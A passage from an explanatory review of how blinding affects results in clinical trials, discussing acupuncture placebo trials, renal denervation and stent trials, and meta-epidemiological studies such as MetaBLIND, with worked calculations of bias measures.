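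The remaining ten trials had three arms: acupuncture, placebo acupuncture and no acupuncture. For the placebo, practitioners typically inserted the needles only superficially, used needles that did not pierce the skin, or chose points that are irrelevant in acupuncture theory. The researchers told patients that they were comparing two kinds of acupuncture with no acupuncture, but not that one kind was a placebo. Patients therefore knew whether they were getting acupuncture, but not whether it was the placebo. Hróbjartsson's team could then use the acupuncture arm in both an open comparison with the untreated arm and a blinded comparison with the placebo arm.

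Let *E*, *P* and *N* be the mean scores with acupuncture (the experimental treatment), placebo acupuncture and no acupuncture, and let SD be the standard deviation. Then:

- SMD in the open comparison = (*E* − *N*) / SD
- SMD in the blinded comparison = (*E* − *P*) / SD
- dSMD = (*E* − *N*) / SD − (*E* − *P*) / SD = (*P* − *N*) / SD

The acupuncture arm cancels out of the dSMD. If mean pain is 40 with acupuncture, 45 with placebo and 57 with no treatment, and the standard deviation is 20, then the open comparison (acupuncture against no treatment) gives −0.85 and the blinded one (acupuncture against placebo) gives −0.25. The dSMD is the difference between them, −0.60, and comparing placebo with no treatment gives the same result.

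In these ten trials, any improvement in a patient's score from a placebo session counts as bias, whether it comes from the patient's hope, the practitioner's attention, a wish to please the practitioner with a good rating, or any physical effect of shallow needling. If shallow needling relieves pain a little, the blinded comparison understates acupuncture's effect and the dSMD overstates the bias. The inert capsules in the Echinacea trial do not raise this problem.

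### The size of the effect

The average dSMD was −0.56, so patients who knew their arm exaggerated the treatment's effect by more than half a standard deviation. That would more than double a true SMD of −0.5. The dSMD was negative in all 12 trials, ranging from −0.12 to −1.06.

| Trials | Number | dSMD (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All trials in the main analysis | 12 | −0.56 (−0.71 to −0.41) |
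| Acupuncture (three arms) | 10 | −0.63 (−0.77 to −0.49) |
| Echinacea and distant healing (four arms) | 2 | −0.17 (−0.41 to 0.07) |
| Separate group: three-arm trials that told patients about the placebo | 12 | −0.26 (−0.37 to −0.16) |

The average is more than twice the −0.23 that the same group found for assessors who knew the arm. The two figures measure different things, though, because the patients' figure also includes changes in their behaviour, their care and how they really felt.

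Acupuncture may produce more bias than the other two treatments because patients meet the practitioner repeatedly, feel the needles and hear an ancient theory of why they work. People with colds had less reason to hope Echinacea would help, because earlier trials had found no clear effect. But the acupuncture trials also differed from the other two in design, and Hróbjartsson and colleagues could not tell which difference mattered.

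Selective reporting may have inflated the average. In the seven trials whose protocols showed no sign that the researchers had picked favourable outcomes, the dSMD was −0.45, compared with −0.74 in the other five. The effect may also fade, as the dSMD was −0.25 (−0.54 to 0.03) in the four trials that recorded symptoms again at a later follow-up.

The exaggeration did not appear when blinded observers measured the outcome. One acupuncture trial timed how long 560 people with osteoarthritis took to get up from a chair and walk, with a dSMD of −0.02 (−0.22 to 0.18). The three osteoarthritis trials averaged −0.54 for pain and other symptoms that patients reported themselves. The Echinacea trial measured an immune-system protein and also found no clear difference between the open and blinded comparisons. Three of the trials that had told patients about the placebo also used blinded observers,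 and their results were all close to zero. The five trials had 1,239 patients in total, too few to exclude a moderate bias.

### Drop-out and co-treatment

Patients who knew they were in the control arm were more likely to drop out. In the ten trials that lasted more than two weeks, an average of 7% dropped out, compared with 4% of blinded controls, a ratio of 1.79 (1.18 to 2.70). They also seemed more likely to seek other treatment. In two trials that counted the patients who did so, the ratio was 1.55 (0.99 to 2.43). In five others that measured how much other treatment patients used, controls who knew their arm used 0.29 standard deviations more.

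Neither co-treatment nor drop-out can explain a dSMD of −0.56. Co-treatment among controls narrows the gap between the arms, so it would reduce the exaggeration. Drop-out could raise the mean pain score of the remaining controls by 0.56 standard deviations only if the 7% who left had scores about eight standard deviations lower than those who stayed (0.56 / 0.07), which is not credible. Most of the effect must therefore come from how patients felt and how they described it. Hróbjartsson and colleagues reach the same conclusion, but their data do not show how much each contributes.

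### Why the figure may not apply to ordinary medicine

All 12 trials tested complementary or alternative treatments. A patient who takes a daily tablet for high cholesterol has little contact with clinicians and may feel nothing, so she has less reason to expect an improvement than someone having a course of acupuncture. Most of the unblinded controls in the review also knew they were getting no treatment, whereas many open-label trials in conventional medicine give the control arm an established treatment, so those patients have less reason to be disappointed.

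The only direct comparison between conventional and complementary treatments comes from the trials that had told patients about the placebo. The dSMD was −0.25 (−0.44 to −0.06) in the four that tested conventional treatments and −0.29 in the eight that tested complementary ones. These figures probably understate the effect of knowing the arm, because patients who have heard that their treatment might be a placebo are likely to hope for less. The results suggest that patients exaggerate the effects of conventional treatments too, but four trials are too few to show by how much.

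Running separate blind and open trials of the same treatment is a weaker substitute, because different people may agree to join each one. *Results from a blind and a non-blind randomised trial run in parallel* describes two such trials of postmenopausal hormone therapy in Estonia and gives this as a possible reason for differences in their outcomes.

### Renal denervation

Trials of procedures give more evidence from conventional medicine, although they rarely randomise what patients know. Researchers usually run an open trial first and a sham-controlled one later. A sham is a placebo procedure in which the patient has the preparation and perhaps an incision or a catheter, but not the part that is supposed to work.

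Renal denervation is a treatment for high blood pressure in which a doctor passes a catheter into the kidney arteries and destroys nerves in their walls with energy such as radio waves. *Renal sympathetic denervation in patients with treatment-resistant hypertension (The Symplicity HTN-2 Trial)* (2010) reported an open trial in people whose blood pressure stayed high on three or more drugs. The control patients had no procedure and continued with their drugs. Bhatt, Kandzari and colleagues (2014), in *A Controlled Trial of Renal Denervation for Resistant Hypertension*, then reported SYMPLICITY HTN-3, in which the control patients had a sham procedure. Like the treated patients, they had an X-ray examination of the kidney arteries through a puncture in the groin, but they had no denervation. Neither the patients nor the staff who measured their blood pressure knew who had received denervation.

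The table shows changes in systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) after six months, in mm Hg. The 24-hour figures for HTN-2 come from *Renal Denervation after Symplicity HTN-3* and cover only 45 of that trial's patients.

| | HTN-2 (open) | HTN-3 (sham-controlled) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients randomised | 106 | 535 |
| Office reading, denervation | −32 | −14.1 |
| Office reading, control | +1 | −11.7 |
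| Difference between arms | −33 | −2.4 (−6.9 to 2.1) |
| 24-hour monitor, denervation and control | −11 and −3 | −6.8 and −4.8 |

The apparent benefit shrank from 33 mm Hg in the open trial to 2.4 in HTN-3, which chance could explain. Of the 31 mm Hg difference, about 13 came from a larger fall in the control arm and about 18 from a smaller fall in the treated arm. The treated patients in HTN-3 also didn't know they had received the real procedure, so they may have expected less benefit than those in the open trial.

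Knowing the arm may affect even blood pressure, which seems more objective than pain. Patients who have just had a new procedure may take their tablets more faithfully, and staff who know the arm may repeat readings selectively. A monitor worn for 24 hours takes readings automatically, which leaves staff less discretion. On that measure, the advantage in HTN-2 was only 8 mm Hg, even though the trial was open.

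The trials differed in more than blinding. *Novel approaches for treating hypertension* cites a later analysis which found that doctors in HTN-3 had rarely achieved complete denervation, probably because they lacked experience. *Renal denervation is effective in reducing blood pressure in patients with CKD* also lists racial and socioeconomic factors and changes in the patients' drugs. Bhatt and colleagues found no sign that doctors who did more procedures got better results, but they had no practical test of whether the nerves had been destroyed and could not confirm that patients were taking their drugs.

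Another possible cause is regression to the mean. Both trials enrolled people because their blood pressure was high, and some will have qualified on a day when it was unusually high. Their next readings would tend to be lower even without treatment. This would normally lower readings in both arms similarly, so it is surprising that the controls' readings stayed flat in HTN-2. *Renal sympathetic denervation 2024 in Austria*, a set of recommendations for doctors, attributes the early results to regression to the mean, uneven handling of the data, and better use of drugs by patients who had the procedure.

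HTN-3's confidence interval allowed for a benefit of almost 7 mm Hg, so the trial didn't show that denervation is useless. Later trials used improved catheters and better-trained doctors. One of them, described in the American College of Cardiology's *Efficacy of Catheter-Based Renal Denervation in the Absence of Antihypertensive Medications* (2020), compared denervation with a sham in 331 patients taking no blood pressure drugs. After three months, denervation had lowered office pressure by 6.5 mm Hg more than the sham and 24-hour pressure by 3.9 mm Hg more, according to HCPLive's *Renal Denervation Effective at Reducing Blood Pressure*.

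The benefit was harder to find in patients who stayed on their drugs. *Consensus statement on renal denervation*, by a joint committee of Japanese medical societies, compares three later trials in such patients. In two of them, blood pressure also fell in the sham arm, and the difference between the arms was not significant.

*Renal Denervation Effects on Blood Pressure in Resistant and Uncontrolled Hypertension* pooled 16 sham-controlled trials with 2,819 patients and found that denervation lowered office blood pressure by an average of 4.3 mm Hg more than sham (2.8 to 5.7), and 24-hour pressure by 2.6 mm Hg more. It rated the certainty of most of its results as very low. The office effect lies inside the interval from HTN-3 and is about an eighth of the effect in HTN-2. Incomplete denervation in HTN-3 can explain only a small part of the gap between the two trials, unless the later procedures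 were also largely ineffective. However, some patients in the later trials had milder hypertension, which left less room for their blood pressure to fall.

### Stents for angina

Stable angina is chest pain during exertion, caused by narrowed arteries that supply too little blood to the heart. In percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI), a doctor widens the artery with a balloon and usually leaves in a stent, a small tube that holds it open. Three large trials, COURAGE, FAME 2 and ISCHEMIA, found that symptoms improved faster after such procedures than with drugs alone. However, *The role of cardiac imaging in the post-ISCHEMIA world* points out that none of the trials used blinding or a placebo.

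*Percutaneous coronary intervention in stable angina (ORBITA)*, published in 2018, compared percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI) with a placebo procedure in 200 people with a severely narrowed artery. Researchers spent six weeks adjusting each patient's drugs, then randomly assigned the patients to one of the two procedures. Six weeks later, PCI had increased the time that patients could exercise by 16.6 seconds more than the placebo had (confidence interval −8.9 to 42.0).

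This result doesn't show that stents do nothing for angina, though many readers took it that way. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Objective Randomized Blinded Investigation With Optimal Medical Therapy of Angioplasty* (2017), the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. A reanalysis, *Dobutamine Stress Echocardiography Ischemia as a Predictor of the Placebo-Controlled Efficacy*, found that PCI relieved angina more than the placebo did in patients whose hearts showed a clear shortage of blood during a stress test. The drugs may also have left little angina for a stent to relieve.

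*A Placebo-controlled Trial of Percutaneous Coronary Intervention for Stable Angina* (Rajkumar, Foley and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of ORBITA-2, which tested that last explanation. The trial's 301 patients stopped their angina drugs before the procedure. They wore headphones playing music, and doctors sedated them until they no longer responded to speech or touch. The staff who looked after them later didn't know who had received a stent. For the next 12 weeks, patients recorded their angina every day on a smartphone.

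This time PCI clearly outperformed the placebo. Patients averaged 0.3 episodes of angina a day after PCI and 0.7 after the placebo. At the end, 40% of the PCI group were free of angina, compared with 15% of the placebo group, and the PCI group could exercise 59.5 seconds longer (16.0 to 103.0). By then some patients were guessing their arm better than chance, but tests before they left hospital had shown that the blinding worked, and the benefit had appeared immediately.

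The two trials' results are compatible. Patients in ORBITA received a stent in addition to intensive drug treatment, while those in ORBITA-2 received one largely instead of drugs. The trials' confidence intervals for exercise time overlap, so chance may also account for some of the difference.

Rajkumar and colleagues also compare their result with the 96-second benefit estimated for balloon angioplasty, the forerunner of stenting, in an open trial three decades earlier. Their blinded estimate is 37 seconds lower, even though the technology had improved. The difference is only a rough guide to the effect of knowing the arm, because the trials also differed in their patients and control treatments. But it fits the pattern in renal denervation, where blinding reduced the apparent benefit without removing it.

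### Bias, or part of the treatment?

Suppose a woman's knee hurts less partly because she knows she has had acupuncture. A researcher who wants to know whether the needles work will treat that part of her relief as bias. Her doctor may reply that it is still relief, and that patients outside a trial don't have to wonder whether their acupuncture was real. On this view, a blinded trial leaves out some of the relief that patients get in ordinary care.

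Hróbjartsson and colleagues accept that both positions can be right, and contrast pragmatic trials with explanatory ones, which aim to isolate one component of a treatment. Co-treatment can also be seen both ways. If people who don't get acupuncture buy more painkillers, the extra painkillers obscure the effect of the needles, but they are also a consequence of not offering acupuncture.

In the notation from the first section, the effect of the ingredient is *t*, and the effect of offering it openly is *t* + (*c*₁ − *c*₀). The estimate from an open-label trial with patient-reported outcomes also includes (*m*₁ − *m*₀). If hopeful patients describe the same pain more favourably, that estimate overstates even the effect of the open offer.

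The walking test in the acupuncture trial is weak evidence that this happens. If knowing their arm had really eased patients' knee pain by half a standard deviation, they might have walked faster, but they did not. However, this is only one trial, and people can have less pain without walking faster.

Controls may also feel disappointed at missing a promising procedure, while people in ordinary care who never heard of it do not. *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching* includes this distinction in its definition of performance bias, which covers behaviour that differs between the trial and real-world use. In the back-pain example, the open offer seemed to be worth 7 points, 5 from the tablet and 2 from extra attention. If disappointment had also made the controls a point worse, the trial would have measured a difference of 8 points, even with perfectly accurate reporting.

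The effect of expectations may also change after the trial, as people's beliefs about the treatment change. A patient who hears that denervation lowers blood pressure by 33 mm Hg may respond differently from one who hears that the drop is 4 mm Hg. A doctor could preserve the larger response only by withholding the better evidence from patients.

Rajkumar and colleagues argue that doctors need to know the size of a procedure's physical effect, particularly when it carries risks and costs. If most of the benefit came from expectation, a safer treatment might provide the same relief. They note that the 59.5 seconds of extra exercise after PCI is similar to the 48 to 55 seconds that a full dose of a single angina drug had achieved in earlier trials. A patient choosing between a stent and a tablet will know which one she gets and may expect something from either. She can't choose between them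 using an open comparison of the stent with no treatment, because the result includes the effect of expecting the stent to help but leaves out any such effect for the tablet. She needs a trial that gives both treatments openly and measures the results in a way that patients' hopes cannot influence.

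## Why do comparisons across hundreds of trials disagree about blinding?

Few trials randomise what patients know or have two assessors score every outcome. But researchers have tested many treatments in both blinded and unblinded trials, so comparing these trials covers far more of medicine than the reviews in the last two sections. Early comparisons found that unblinded trials exaggerate benefits, while a large recent one found no average difference.

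### How a meta-epidemiological study works

A meta-epidemiological study starts with a collection of meta-analyses, each pooling trials of roughly the same question. Researchers sort the trials in each meta-analysis into blinded and unblinded groups, estimate the treatment's effect in each group, and calculate one ratio of odds ratios (ROR) per meta-analysis. They then average the logarithms of these ratios, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. The table shows the calculation with invented numbers.

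| Meta-analysis | Odds ratio, blinded trials | Odds ratio, unblinded trials | ROR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tablet for back pain | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Dressing for leg ulcers | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Drug for insomnia | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.10 |

If all three have equal weight, the mean log ROR is −0.04 and the pooled ROR is 0.96. On average, the unblinded trials exaggerate the benefit by 4%, but they exaggerate it by 20% for back pain and show less benefit than the blinded trials for insomnia.

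Comparing blinded with unblinded trials within each meta-analysis keeps differences between treatments out of the result. Suppose most drug trials are blinded, most surgical trials are not, and surgery works better. A comparison of all blinded trials with all unblinded ones would then find larger effects in the unblinded trials even if nobody was biased. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016), a review of 24 meta-epidemiological studies, excluded unmatched comparisons for this reason.

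Even within the same meta-analysis, the unblinded trials may be smaller than the blinded ones, enrol different patients or use a different dose. Nobody assigned blinding to trials at random, so the comparison between trials is observational even though patients within each trial were randomized.

### From Schulz to Savović

In a 1995 study, Kenneth Schulz and colleagues found more beneficial results in trials that had inadequate allocation concealment or were not double-blind. Page and colleagues call it the landmark study in this field. In 2008 Wood and colleagues combined its data with those of two similar studies. In 2012 Savović and colleagues added four more to form a database called BRANDO, and removed meta-analyses that appeared in more than one of the seven studies.

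The BRANDO analysis of double-blinding covered 104 meta-analyses with 1,057 trials, according to *Bias due to a lack of blinding*, a discussion on an online forum. The ROR was 0.87, meaning that trials that were not double-blind, or whose blinding was unclear, exaggerated effects by 13% on average. The bias seems larger for subjective outcomes. Page and colleagues found one study of double-blinding that reported subjective outcomes separately, with an ROR of 0.77 (0.61 to 0.93).

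These results are not fully independent, because Wood's data include Schulz's, and BRANDO includes both. The studies also rely on the ambiguous label "double-blind", so they can't separate the effects of patients' hopes from those of assessors' bias.

In 2018, Savović and colleagues instead used the risk-of-bias ratings in systematic reviews by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. Pitre and colleagues warn that such ratings are an imperfect guide to blinding. A reviewer may give an open-label trial a good rating because she thinks blinding wouldn't have mattered for its outcome.

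### What MetaBLIND found

Moustgaard and colleagues designed the MetaBLIND study to deal with these problems. They screened 1,042 Cochrane reviews and included 142 meta-analyses containing 1,153 trials. Two researchers independently worked out who had been blinded in each trial, and the team wrote to some trial authors when the publication was unclear. Each of the five main comparisons paired one group of people with one type of outcome.

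| Who was unblinded | Outcome | Meta-analyses (trials) | ROR (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Reported by patients | 18 (132) | 0.91 (0.61 to 1.34) |
| Patients | Reported by blinded observers | 14 (95) | 0.98 (0.69 to 1.39) |
| Care providers | Decided by care providers | 29 (173) | 1.01 (0.84 to 1.19) |
| Care providers | Reported by blinded observers or patients | 13 (91) | 0.97 (0.64 to 1.45) |
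| Assessors | Subjective, reported by observers | 46 (397) | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) |

A credible interval is the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval. All five credible intervals include 1, so none of the comparisons shows that knowing the arm changes results on average. They also all include 0.90, which Pitre and colleagues treat as the smallest exaggeration that matters.

Finer sorting of trials isn't the only reason Moustgaard and colleagues' results differ from BRANDO's. When they compared trials by the label "double-blind", as the earlier studies had, the ROR was 1.02 (0.90 to 1.13) in 74 meta-analyses.

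The bias also did not grow with the subjectivity of the outcome, as the theory predicts it should. For unblinded assessors, the ROR was 0.94 for outcomes that needed little judgment, 1.05 for those that needed a moderate amount, and 1.10 for those that needed the most. This is the reverse of the predicted order, but the intervals are wide enough that the predicted order could still be correct.

#### Average bias and variation in bias

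Because opposite biases can cancel out in an average, MetaBLIND's statistical model has separate terms for the average bias and its variation. In simplified form:

- log odds ratio in an unblinded trial = log odds ratio expected with blinding + β
- β varies around *b*ₘ, the average bias in meta-analysis *m*, with standard deviation κ
- *b*ₘ varies around *b*₀, the average bias over all meta-analyses, with standard deviation φ
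- pooled ROR = exp(*b*₀)

φ (phi) measures how much the bias differs between clinical questions. It would be large if unblinded trials exaggerated the benefit of treatments for pain but not for infection. κ (kappa, unrelated to Cohen's kappa) measures how much the bias differs between trials of the same question, perhaps because one team was more enthusiastic than another.

For patients who reported their own outcomes, κ was 0.22 (0.02 to 0.60) and φ was 0.20 (0.01 to 0.74). Together they give a standard deviation of √(0.22² + 0.20²) = 0.30 for the bias in a single trial. If the pooled ROR of 0.91 were exactly right, about 95% of unblinded trials would have a bias equivalent to an ROR between 0.51 and 1.63. For assessors, κ was 0.05 and φ was 0.09, which gives a narrower range of 0.83 to 1.24.

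These ranges are only illustrative, because the intervals for κ and φ run from almost zero to several times the estimates. The model also assumes that results vary at least as much among unblinded trials as among blinded ones. Moustgaard and colleagues used a newer model without that assumption and found hints that the blinded trials might vary more, but concluded that they had too little information to tell. The two models had already led to opposite conclusions about allocation concealment in the data from Savović's 2018 study.

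#### Two readings of the result

Moustgaard and colleagues found their result surprising, and their abstract offers two explanations without choosing between them. Blinding may matter less than people believe, or the result may reflect the limits of meta-epidemiological studies, such as imprecision and differences between trials that the analysis didn't remove. They recommended that other researchers repeat the study and that trials continue to use blinding where possible.

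### Pitre's survey and the vanishing assessor effect

Pitre and colleagues found 47 studies like these and pooled their results. Of these, 41 compared different trials and six made comparisons within trials. The table shows their results for binary outcomes from comparisons between trials. The adjusted results come from studies that tried to allow for other differences, preferably allocation concealment.

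| Who was unblinded | Unadjusted ROR | Studies | Adjusted ROR | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) | 12 | 1.04 (0.88 to 1.22) | 1 |
| Patients | 0.85 (0.76 to 0.96) | 4 | 0.91 (0.61 to 1.35) | 1 |
| Care providers | 0.92 (0.79 to 1.07) | 4 | 1.03 (0.68 to 1.56) | 1 |
| Patients and care providers | 0.90 (0.77 to 1.05) | 7 | 0.94 (0.86 to 1.02) | 5 |

The two figures in the first row come from different sets of studies, so the difference between them doesn't show that a clear assessor effect disappears once researchers allow for other flaws in the trials. The adjusted figure rests on a single study with 46 meta-analyses and 397 trials, the same counts as MetaBLIND's assessor comparison. MetaBLIND's estimate after adjustment for allocation concealment was also 1.04, with nearly the same interval. Its estimate before adjustment was 1.01, so there was no assessor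 effect in MetaBLIND for the adjustment to remove.

The counts in the next two rows also match MetaBLIND's. Only the last row has several studies on both sides, and there the exaggeration shrinks from 10% to 6%. The survey therefore mostly shows that MetaBLIND's results differ from those in the rest of the literature, and it gives little evidence about how much of the apparent bias comes from other flaws.

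Pitre and colleagues conclude that unblinded trials may modestly exaggerate benefits. They rated most of their evidence as low-certainty because nearly all the studies themselves had a high or probably high risk of bias. Few had adjusted for allocation concealment or published a protocol in advance.

### Wang's survey and the 12 trials behind one number

Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024), in *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials*, reached a stronger conclusion from 41 meta-epidemiological studies. They estimated an ROR of 0.36 (0.28 to 0.48) for patient-reported outcomes when patients knew their arm. A bias that large would make a useless treatment appear to cut the odds of a bad outcome by 64%. For subjective outcomes judged by unblinded assessors, the ROR was 0.69 (0.51 to 0.93).

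The figure for patients looks like a new and alarming result, but it almost certainly repeats an old one. In the 12 trials of complementary and alternative treatments that Hróbjartsson's group reviewed in 2014, the dSMD was −0.56 (−0.71 to −0.41). The formula from the first section, ln(ROR) = 1.81 × dSMD, converts that result as follows:

| | dSMD in the 12 trials | Multiplied by 1.81 | Converted to an ROR | ROR in Wang's survey |
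|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | −0.56 | −1.02 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Lower limit | −0.71 | −1.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Upper limit | −0.41 | −0.74 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

All three numbers match to two decimal places. Pitre and colleagues also found only one study that compared blinded and unblinded patients within trials, the review of those 12.

The survey's forest plots, charts that show how individual studies combine into a pooled estimate, are consistent with this explanation. Wang's doctoral thesis, *Development of an Instrument for Assessing Risk of Bias of Randomized Trials* (2024), lists them in an appendix. Two pool within-trial comparisons for assessors, but none does so for patients, as one would expect if only one such study of patients existed.

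If so, the 0.36 doesn't confirm the result of the 12 trials, and counting both would count the same patients twice. Wang and colleagues also apply the 0.36 to patient-reported outcomes in general, although none of the 12 trials tested a conventional treatment.

### How far apart the results are

The same conversion, dividing the logarithm of each number by 1.81, puts MetaBLIND's result for patients on the dSMD scale. The ROR of 0.91 (0.61 to 1.34) becomes a dSMD of −0.05 (−0.27 to 0.16). The 12 trials gave −0.56 (−0.71 to −0.41), so the intervals don't overlap. If both studies had measured the same quantity without bias, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand attempts.

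The results disagree less about blinding assessors. For binary outcomes, trials with two assessors gave an ROR of 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96), and MetaBLIND gave 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18). Chance would produce a gap this large about once in 25 attempts. The intervals overlap between 0.86 and 0.96, so an exaggeration of around 10% would be compatible with both.

### Other differences between the trials

Blinded trials tend to be better in other ways. In MetaBLIND, the odds of adequate allocation concealment were three times as high when the assessors were blinded, and the odds of complete outcome data were twice as high. If poor concealment also exaggerates benefits, comparing unblinded trials with blinded ones will overstate the effect of blinding. This may explain part of the exaggeration in the earlier studies. It can't explain why MetaBLIND found so little exaggeration, because it would push the ROR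 below 1, toward more exaggeration.

The evidence on concealment suggests that meta-epidemiological studies have trouble separating the effects of different flaws. Page and colleagues found that poor concealment seemed to exaggerate effects on subjective outcomes more than effects on objective outcomes other than death. Concealment affects who enters each arm, so in theory it should matter about as much for a blood test as for a pain score. Trials with poor concealment may be less likely to blind anyone, in which case some of the bias attributed to poor concealment comes from knowing the arm.

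A real bias could stay hidden in MetaBLIND only if some other difference made treatments look *less* effective in unblinded trials. Moustgaard and colleagues suggest that pragmatic trials could create such a difference. These trials are less likely to use blinding, and they may also find smaller benefits because they accept a wider range of patients and do less to ensure that people take their tablets. Suppose a drug has an odds ratio of 0.70 in blinded trials, but its true odds ratio is 0.78 in unblinded pragmatic trials, where many patients skip doses. If knowing the arm exaggerates the benefit by lowering the odds ratio 10%, the observed odds ratio in the pragmatic trials will be 0.78 × 0.90 ≈ 0.70. The ROR will then be about 1, and the comparison will show no bias.

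Selective publication could have a similar effect. If researchers are more likely to leave disappointing results unpublished when the trial was blinded, the published blinded trials will look too favourable.

Moustgaard and colleagues could adjust for only one feature at a time: allocation concealment, missing data, trial size or, in the assessor comparison, patient blinding. The five RORs stayed between 0.89 and 1.08. None of these features captures how pragmatic a trial was. Confounding could therefore still explain the null result, but there is no direct evidence that it does.

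### Trials in the wrong group

Some of the trials that MetaBLIND counted as blinded probably weren't. If a placebo-controlled drug trial was described as double-blind, the team assumed that patients, care providers and assessors were all unaware of the assigned arm unless the publication stated otherwise. But the survey of 200 "double-blind" trials described in the first section found that about one in five had left participants, care providers or data collectors unblinded. *Incorrect blinding assessments are common in meta-analyses published in high impact journals* (2024) points to the same problem in other meta-analyses.

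Such errors make the two groups more alike and pull the ROR towards 1. Let *p* be the share of trials in the "blinded" group that were really unblinded, and *q* the share in the "unblinded" group that were really blinded. If the errors have nothing to do with the size of the bias, then:

observed ln(ROR) = (1 − *p* − *q*) × true ln(ROR)

With *p* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.1, a true ROR of 0.64 would appear as 0.73, and one of 0.36 would appear as 0.49. These are still large exaggerations. To turn 0.36 into MetaBLIND's 0.91, *p* and *q* would have to add up to 0.91, and the labels would then barely distinguish blinded trials from unblinded ones.

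Another check also doesn't support this explanation. Moustgaard and colleagues had placed trials with unclear blinding in the unblinded group. If those trials had been diluting a real bias, removing them should have lowered the ROR. Instead, removing them raised the ROR for patient-reported outcomes from 0.91 to 1.10 (0.72 to 1.69). The team had also planned to compare only trials whose blinding status was certain, but there were too few. Misclassification probably hides some bias in MetaBLIND, but it can't explain most of the gap.

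### Different treatments and outcomes

In MetaBLIND's first comparison, only one of the 18 meta-analyses, with five trials, concerned complementary or alternative medicine, whereas all 12 trials in Hróbjartsson's review tested such treatments. If these treatments raise more hope than conventional ones, both results could be correct for the treatments they cover.

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomized clinical trials*, provide a partial test of whether the type of treatment explains the conflict. They included only acupuncture trials and compared blinded with unblinded ones, using 96 meta-analyses with 1,012 trials. If it does, their results should resemble those of Hróbjartsson's acupuncture trials, which had a dSMD of −0.63 (−0.77 to −0.49).

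| Outcome reported by patients | Meta-analyses | Long's result | As a dSMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 18 | ROR 1.08 (0.79 to 1.49) | 0.04 (−0.13 to 0.22) |
| Continuous | 10 | dSMD −0.38 (−0.96 to 0.20) | −0.38 (−0.96 to 0.20) |

The binary outcomes show no sign of bias and clearly conflict with the earlier figure. The continuous outcomes, such as pain scores, are compatible with both that figure and no bias. Long and colleagues conclude that blinding does not significantly influence the measured effect of acupuncture, which is a strong claim given an interval that reaches −0.96. Still, their binary result suggests that the type of treatment is not the whole explanation.

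What the control arm receives may matter too, since most of the unblinded controls in Hróbjartsson's review knew they were getting no treatment. Of the 132 trials in MetaBLIND's first comparison, 20 belonged to meta-analyses that used an active treatment as the control, and 76 to meta-analyses that used standard care.

The outcomes differed even more. Only eight of the 132 trials were in meta-analyses of pain, and 68 tested knowledge recall. A knowledge test counts as patient-reported because patients supply the answers, but hope can lower a pain rating far more easily than it can help someone remember a fact. Including knowledge tests would bring the average closer to 1 even if unblinded patients greatly exaggerated their pain relief.

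The 68 trials probably influence the average less than their number suggests, because MetaBLIND averages across meta-analyses, and all the trials whose outcomes didn't fit one of its named categories came from five of the 18 meta-analyses. Even so, the ROR of 0.91 is a poor estimate of how much effects are inflated when patients who know their arm rate their own pain.

### Too few useful comparisons

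MetaBLIND's total of 1,153 trials makes it look more precise than it is. Only 33 of the 132 trials in the first comparison had blinded patients, an average of fewer than two per meta-analysis. In 17 of the 18 meta-analyses, either the blinded or the unblinded group contained no more than two trials. When a group has so few trials, an unusual dose or unusually ill patients in one of them can determine the ROR for the whole meta-analysis.

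This explains why the interval stretches from 0.61 to 1.34, but that interval already includes ordinary random error. Imprecision therefore can't explain why MetaBLIND's result for patients lies so far from that of the 12 trials. It better explains why MetaBLIND disagrees with other comparisons between trials, since Pitre's pooled ROR of 0.85 for unblinded patients and BRANDO's 0.87 for the lack of double-blinding both lie well inside MetaBLIND's interval for patients.

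The way meta-analyses are selected creates a problem that more data of the same kind wouldn't solve. A meta-analysis is useful for this comparison only if it contains both blinded and unblinded trials. Where researchers think blinding is essential, every trial may be blinded, and those may be the questions on which knowing the arm biases results most. Moustgaard and colleagues add that reviewers may be more willing to pool the two kinds of trial when their results agree. Both effects would leave MetaBLIND with questions on which blinding matters less than usual.

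### Biases in opposite directions

Suppose that half of the meta-analyses in MetaBLIND had an ROR of 1.33 and half had one of 0.73, matching the opposite biases in the time-to-event trials described earlier. The average would be 0.99, almost exactly what MetaBLIND found for assessors.

MetaBLIND's estimate of φ allows a rough check of that example. The logarithms of the two ratios are 0.29 and −0.31, so φ would be about 0.30. MetaBLIND estimated φ at 0.09 for assessors, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.31. Cancellation on this scale is therefore possible, since 0.30 is just inside the interval, but the estimate suggests much smaller differences between clinical questions. For patients who reported their own outcomes, the interval extends to 0.74, which allows much larger biases in both directions.

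Mistakes about which treatment is the new one would also make biases cancel out. If assessors favour new drugs and a researcher labels the old drug as the experimental one, an exaggeration of the new drug's effect will enter the average as an underestimate. Moustgaard, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Ten Questions to Consider When Interpreting Results of a Meta-Epidemiological Study*, advise readers to check for this. The MetaBLIND team removed 28 meta-analyses in which the experimental treatment was unclear, so such mistakes are unlikely to be a major problem in their study.

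The bias favoured the treatment in all 12 trials. Biases in opposite directions cancelling out could therefore reconcile MetaBLIND with those trials only if MetaBLIND included many treatments that patients underrated when they knew their arm. The most convincing explanation for the disagreement over blinding patients is that the treatments, controls and outcomes differed, though confounding between trials may also contribute. The disagreement over blinding assessors is smaller and could come from a mix of chance, misclassification and confounding.

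More comparisons between existing trials would face many of the same difficulties. Pitre and colleagues recommend studies within a trial, which use an ongoing trial to test a method of running trials. For example, a trial of a conventional painkiller could randomise what patients know about their treatment, as the trials of Echinacea and distant healing did. That would directly measure the bias for the kind of treatment on which the evidence is weakest.

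## What if participants guess their arm despite the blinding?

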